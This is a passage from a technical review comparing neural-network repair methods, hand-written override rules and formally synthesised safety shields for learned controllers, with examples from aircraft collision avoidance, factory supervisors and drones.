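Engineers who know which decisions are wrong can also correct the network itself. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest change to the weights that gives the right answers on a list of inputs the network gets wrong. Searching over all the weights at once is too hard, so they change one layer at a time. They build a second network whose inputs are the changes to that layer's weights, and use a verification tool to check whether changes of at most δ can correct the outputs. They use binary search to find the smallest δ that works.

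Their example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. For inputs 3 and 4, the hidden neurons have values 0 and 2, and the outputs are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second label. Suppose the first output should be at least as high as the second. The smallest repair to the output layer, measured by the largest change to any one weight, changes two weights by 1 each. Both outputs become 0, which meets the requirement.

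This small repair has a drastic effect on other inputs. It sets both weights on the connections from the second hidden neuron to 0, so that neuron no longer affects the outputs. For every input, the outputs are now h and −h, where h is the value of the first hidden neuron. Because h is never negative, the second label can never score higher than the first. For the inputs 1 and 0, for example, the repair changes the outputs from −1 and 1 to 1 and −1, which reverses the decision even though nobody requested that change.

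The same thing happened in a larger network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had learned unusual labels for 100 secret images, which allow its owner to identify copies. Goldberger and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the output layer that would alter one image's label. When they minimised the largest change to any weight, average accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 97% to 87%. When they minimised the sum of the changes, average accuracy fell to 94%, but the worst case was 56%. Changing five images' labels at once while minimising the largest change reduced average accuracy to 59%.

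They also tried to repair a network that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. After each repair, a verification tool searched for another input that violated the requirement and added it to the list. They stopped the process after several days, while the tool was still checking the third repair.

### Local patches

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, measure the change in the network's outputs instead of its weights. Their method, REASSURE, uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function within each. For a faulty region A, it adds a small patch network h to the original network f:

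repaired output = f(x) + h(x)

Inside A, h is a linear correction that makes the output meet the requirement, and it drops to zero within a narrow strip around A. The engineer can choose the width of the strip. Regions that do not border A keep exactly the same outputs. Fu and Li prove that, if the strip is narrow enough, h does not make any correct neighbouring region incorrect. No other repair that is linear on A has a smaller maximum change in the output.

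A repair can have a small maximum change and still alter many outputs, including permitted ones. Suppose that for inputs x between 0 and 10, a network outputs a steering angle of 25 + x degrees, and the limit is 30. Adding the patch −x/2 reduces the largest angle from 35 to 30 degrees. This maximum change of 5 degrees is the smallest any repair can have. But at x = 4, the patch also changes a permitted angle of 29 degrees to 27. An override rule that replaces any angle above 30 degrees with 30 has the same maximum change and keeps the angle at 29 degrees when x = 4.

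On the digit network of Goldberger and colleagues, REASSURE changed the labels of all 100 secret images while accuracy stayed at 96.8%. The smallest weight changes that did the same reduced accuracy to 5.1%. Fu and Li also repaired 87 faulty regions in a simplified aircraft collision avoidance network. The repair took 2.5 seconds and reduced accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%. All 79 correct regions they checked for side effects stayed correct.

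### Repairs that look several steps ahead

REASSURE corrects a decision once somebody has specified the right output. In a control loop, the decision that needs correcting may come long before the failure. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) present ReachECO, a method that finds the decision to change.

The controllers learn by gradient descent, as ordinary neural networks do, but convert exactly into circuits of true-or-false operations. Each controller divides the state space into cells and takes the same action throughout a cell. ReachECO calculates, one step at a time, which states the plant can reach under the controller. When it finds a possible violation, it looks for another action that avoids the violation. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that lets the plant stay safe one step longer.

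The car from the safety game has a network that always drives as fast as it can. ReachECO would first try braking at distance 2 and speed 3. That is too late, so it would go back to distance 5 and speed 3, where braking still helps. The shield computed from the full game also first intervenes there, but computing it requires considering every state, whereas ReachECO starts from the states this controller can reach.

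Different failures can require different actions in the same cell, so ReachECO has to find a set of actions that fixes all the failures together. If it succeeds, it changes the circuit for the affected cells and leaves the controller's action in every other cell unchanged. It then resumes the safety calculation from the earliest step the repair could affect, because the new actions may lead the plant into other cells. It can also fail to find a repair, partly because it overestimates the set of reachable states and needs a repair that is safe for all of them. Kresse and colleagues used it to repair unsafe controllers in simulations of adaptive cruise control, docking and driving a car.

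Each changed cell acts like one of Katz's override rules, where P is the condition that the state lies in the cell, Q is "true", and α is the new action. Unlike Katz's rules, it becomes part of the controller, so no separate shield has to run beside it.

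## Synthesised and hand-written rules compared

No published experiment appears to have tested a hand-written override rule and a synthesised shield on the same neural network controller. Researchers who write rules by hand usually compare the controller with and without them, as Ashrov and Katz did in *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules*. Researchers who synthesise shields mostly compare them with other synthesised shields. Shi and colleagues measured Aegis against an older synthesis method, and all three baselines in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) are synthesised shields. Baheri and Wei did compare their shield with a simple rule based on log counts, but they counted the actions each forbade, not how often each changed a controller's choice. The comparison therefore relies on argument, separate experiments and one related case from aviation.

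### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) describes the logic of the established system, TCAS, as hand-crafted over many years, with many tuned parameters and heuristic rules. ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, takes its advice from a table that an algorithm computes from a probabilistic model and a set of costs, much like the traffic shield of Avni and colleagues.

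ACAS X, whose logic is computed, reduced both the risk of collision and the alert rate by 59% compared with TCAS. However, engineers had spent fifteen months tuning that logic to suit pilots and air traffic control, so the figures reflect their work as well as the algorithm. Both systems advise pilots rather than override a neural network.

### Faults where synthesis adds little

For DeepRM's missing-job error, a shield would do exactly what Katz's scenario does. The specification is "never schedule a job from an empty slot". A violation can be detected in the same step, and "pass" is always available and never violates the specification. The controller can therefore avoid a violation from every state, so the safety game removes nothing and the shield blocks only the empty slots.

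The same is true of any requirement that a program can check from the current state and action alone, as long as every state has an action that meets it. Engineers can check this condition before they compute anything. For industrial controllers, *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) similarly looks for properties of a model that show in advance that synthesis is unnecessary.

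### Faults that an author can miss

Synthesis is more useful when harm is delayed. When the car is approaching a wall, a rule that looks one step ahead brakes too late, while the synthesised shield brakes at the last moment when braking still helps.

*Integration of Supervisory Control Synthesis in Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Baeten, van de Mortel-Fronczak and Rooda, 2016) gives a factory example in which the obvious repair creates a new fault. A vehicle carries workpieces from machine 1 to machine 2, and from machine 2 to a store. It holds one workpiece at a time, and each machine stays occupied until the vehicle collects its workpiece. The controller decides when each machine may take a new workpiece. Without restrictions, the system can lock up with a workpiece in each machine and a third on the vehicle, waiting for machine 2.

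The algorithm works backwards from this deadlock:

1. If both machines are occupied and the vehicle is empty, the vehicle may collect from machine 1 first, and the deadlock can no longer be avoided. The algorithm therefore forbids either machine to start while the other is occupied.
2. This creates a new deadlock. If machine 1 starts while the vehicle is carrying a workpiece to machine 2, machine 2 may not accept it, and the vehicle cannot put it down anywhere else.
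3. The algorithm therefore also forbids machine 1 to start while the vehicle is carrying a workpiece to machine 2.

The result amounts to a short rule that an engineer could have written by hand: machine 1 may start only if no workpiece is in machine 2 or on its way there. But an engineer who stopped after the first repair would have made things worse, because that repair introduces a deadlock that can occur after three events, while the original deadlock needs six.

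Synthesis can also help when rules interact. Katz's two scenarios deadlock when one forces an action that the other forbids after three repetitions. If an engineer entered both as requirements, a synthesis tool would report that no shield exists, because the first scenario's condition might hold four times in a row. Katz's model checker also finds this conflict.

The two approaches differ if the condition can hold for at most two rounds in a row. A shield then exists, but it must leave room for two forced rounds of y2 within the limit of three. When neither action is forced, it therefore allows y2 only if the previous action was not y2. The hand-written scenarios lack this restriction, so the network may choose y2 twice. The first scenario then forces y2 a third time, and the system halts if the condition still holds in the fourth round.

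### Knowledge outside the specification

Hand-written rules can also draw on information that is in neither the specification nor the plant model. Ashrov and Katz noticed that their weaker Turtlebot networks often crashed after taking actions they had given a low probability. These networks pick each action at random from a probability distribution over "forward", "left" and "right". The hand-written rule repeats the pick until it gets an action whose probability reaches a set threshold.

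The rule greatly reduced collisions. The robots also solved more mazes and needed fewer steps on average, although the benefit was smaller for the best networks. A shield computed from "do not hit obstacles" and a model of the robot would not reject an action merely because the network gave it a low probability.

However, the rule guarantees nothing. A network can give a high probability to an action that leads into a wall. If all three probabilities are below the threshold, the rule repeats the draw forever unless it includes another way to stop.

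### The argument for synthesis

The case for computing a rule depends on four premises:

1. The specification captures what people want.
2. The model includes everything that can happen.
3. The sensors report the plant's true state.
4. The computation is feasible.

If all four premises hold, a maximally permissive shield guarantees the safety requirement, and no safe hand-written rule can allow more actions, but each premise can fail in practice.

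Synthesis can move human error from the rules to the specification, which people write by hand. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports a multi-year study of how people understand linear temporal logic. Participants made mistakes both in translating formulas into English and in translating English into formulas. Anyone who specifies a shield has to do the latter.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can spot a faulty specification. In the study, 62 people judged whether every plan that met a given specification would win a game of capture the flag for their team. They answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognised the valid specifications, but more often than not they accepted those that allowed the team to lose, which is the dangerous mistake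 for a shield. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Presenting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

Language models do not yet solve this problem. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on faulty programs, where a correct specification should expose the fault. The stronger models wrote more specifications that the checking tool accepted, but not correspondingly more that matched the requirements.

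Defenders of synthesis can reply that someone writing a rule by hand also has to know what the system should do, and must then work out when and how to intervene. Baeten and colleagues describe synthesis as moving the work from implementing and debugging a controller to defining its requirements. This is a clear gain when the requirement is much simpler than the rule. For example, "Do not hit the wall" is easier to get right than a formula for braking distance. But for DeepRM, the requirement and the rule are equally simple. Siu and colleagues did not test how well people check hand-written rules, so their results do not show that specifications are harder to check than hand-written rules.

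A controller can also meet a specification in an unintended way. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, computed supervisors that choose a robot's next action after each success or failure. Their specifications combine goals with assumptions about the environment. A supervisor can sometimes meet such a specification without reaching its goal, by making an assumption impossible to fulfil. In tests on four kinds of task, from making coffee to flying a quadcopter, some specifications produced supervisors that could enter cycles from which the goal was unreachable.

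Errors in the model are harder to notice when they make it too optimistic. If synthesis produces an unnecessarily strict shield, or no shield, engineers have a reason to investigate, but a shield computed from a model that omits a real danger looks normal. *What Information Really Matters in Supervisor Reduction?* (2016) describes the real challenge as determining whether the model and the requirements are correct when synthesis has succeeded. Hand-written rules also depend on assumptions about the plant, but the engineers who write the rules may never write those assumptions down. An explicit model can be compared with recorded data.

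Both kinds of rule need accurate sensors, but a crude rule can tolerate larger errors than a shield that assumes perfect readings. In the car example, the rule "brake whenever d ≤ 8" stays safe even if the sensor overstates the distance by three units. If engineers include the sensor error in the shield's model, the algorithm computes the margin they would otherwise have to guess.

Computation remains a serious obstacle to synthesis. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* notes that supervisory control theory, which also computes maximally permissive controllers, still lacked wide industrial acceptance after 30 years of research, and that its algorithms often do not scale. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that, for efficiency, engineers usually do not compute the most permissive version of shields that handle numbers. To reduce the computation, engineers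 can divide a large system into modules and compute a supervisor for each. Baeten and colleagues describe industrial cases in which engineers integrated computed supervisors into existing control platforms.

### When no shield exists

A specification is unrealisable if the environment can force a violation whatever the shield does. The algorithm then returns no shield. This failure is a useful warning, but it doesn't show the engineer what to change. A synthesis tool can return the environment's winning strategy, but that may be too complicated to understand.

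Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for a short demonstration instead. In their first example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the shield answers with an integer y. There are two requirements:

- If x < 2, then y must be greater than 1 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 2, then y must be less than x at the same step.

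The environment can win by choosing 1 and then 2. At the second step, y must be greater than 1 and less than 2, and no such integer exists.

To find this sequence, the method writes out the requirements for k steps and asks a solver whether

∃ x₁, …, xₖ ∀ y₁, …, yₖ : ¬(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₖ)

φᵢ stands for the requirements at step i. The formula is true if some sequence of inputs causes a violation for every sequence of outputs. Anything required after step k counts as fulfilled. For k = 1 the solver finds no such input sequence, and for k = 2 it can return x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.

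This explanation is "unconditional", because the environment's choices do not depend on the shield's. Sometimes no such explanation exists. Consider three requirements from another of their examples:

- If 5 ≤ x < 10, the next y must be greater than 9 if the current y is negative, and at most 9 otherwise.
- If 10 ≤ x ≤ 15, then y must be less than x.
- If x > 15, then y must be greater than x.

The environment's first input is 7, and its next input depends on the shield's output y. If y is negative, the next input is 10, so y must be greater than 9 and less than 10. Otherwise, the next input is 18, so y must be at most 9 and greater than 18. The solver finds such "conditional" explanations by letting each input depend on the earlier outputs.

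The two kinds of explanation can reveal different problems. In a case study, engineers train a drone to fly around obstacles in the wind, then find that the specification for its shield is unrealisable. An unconditional explanation shows the wind pushing the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does, so the modelled wind is too strong. This fits the simulator's default settings, in which the drone can move itself at most 0.5 units per step along each axis and the wind can push it up to 0.6. In a conditional explanation, the drone recovers from one gust, then a stronger one pushes it the opposite way. This suggests the model lets the wind change direction unrealistically fast.

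Engineers could respond by assuming limits on the wind's strength or how quickly it changes. That may make the specification realisable, but the drone is safe only if the real wind stays within those limits.

The tests covered two versions each of eight industrial specifications. Converting a specification into true-or-false form took 3 to 7 seconds, and searching up to 100 steps for an unconditional explanation then took 8 to 14 seconds. Searching for a conditional explanation took far longer, between about six minutes and an hour and a half for up to 10 steps, and only half of the 16 searches of up to 20 steps finished. With a time step of 0.2 seconds, 20 steps cover only four seconds of behaviour.

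### Reading, changing and running the rule

Katz's scenario for DeepRM fits in about twenty lines of code, while the traffic shield of Avni and colleagues is a table with 2,592 entries. Algorithms can shrink such a controller, but finding the smallest equivalent one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A winning region is also harder to interpret than a single strategy, as Rodríguez and colleagues note, so the shields that interfere least can be the hardest to read.

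Hand-written rules also become hard to read as they accumulate. A specialist quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that only "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode" of TCAS. Ease of upgrading was an important reason for designing ACAS X from scratch.

Other evidence suggests that computed rules are easier to adapt. *Application of supervisory control synthesis to MRI scanners*, by Theunissen, Petreczky and colleagues, describes a computed controller for a scanner's patient table. Their experiments indicated that synthesis made the controller easier to adapt to new requirements. Zhu and colleagues found that when a plant changes slightly, computing a new shield takes much less time than training a new network. In one test, a network failed 3 times in 1,000 runs, and the shield prevented the failures with 8 interventions.

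For a small, isolated fault, adding one scenario may be quicker than building a model. Changing a specification can also alter many entries in a computed table, so engineers may have to repeat tests that the old shield passed. However, they can automatically compare the old and new tables to find every state where the allowed actions differ.

How long a rule takes to run depends more on its form than on whether it was synthesised or written by hand. A simple hand-written rule needs a few comparisons, and a table needs one look-up. ACAS X looks up the cost of each possible instruction every second and selects the one with the lowest cost. Shields that call a solver for each correction take longer.

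A short program can check a table that lists the allowed actions for each state in the winning region W, even if the table has thousands of entries and nobody could audit it by reading. The program has to confirm that W contains the starting state and no unsafe state, that every state in W has at least one allowed action, and that every allowed action keeps the system in W whatever the environment does. This check takes one pass through the table and does not rely on the software that computed it. People still have to judge whether the model and the specification are right, which requires both someone who knows the plant and someone who can read the formulas.

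### Mixed designs

Engineers do not have to choose between writing everything by hand and computing everything. Several existing designs divide the work:

| Design | People provide | Software does |
|---|---|---|
| Katz | Scenarios | Searches for deadlocks and returns inputs that cause them |
| Bombarda and colleagues | Rules and invariants | Proves that the rules satisfy the invariants |
| Pranger and Könighofer | A simulated environment and a safety property | Writes a readable model, then computes the shield |
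| Conner and colleagues | The robot's abilities and the task | Writes the specification, computes a supervisor and checks it for traps |

In Katz's design, the engineer corrects the conflicting scenarios and reruns the check, and the rules stay readable. The check finds contradictions but does not show whether a rule intervenes more than necessary.

Conner and colleagues check the supervisor after synthesis, because a realisable specification does not guarantee a useful result. Their software looks for deadlocks, breaches of the protocol between the supervisor and the robot, and states from which the goal is unreachable. If it confirms a fault, it does not turn the supervisor into an executable program.

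Engineers can also use a computed shield to check a hand-written rule. If the model is small enough to solve, they can compute the winning region and compare the two rules state by state. The hand-written rule misses a danger if it allows an action that the shield blocks, and it interferes more than safety requires if it blocks an action that the shield allows. Simulating the network would then show how often it reaches the states where the rules differ. The engineers could correct the hand-written rule and deploy it without the shield.
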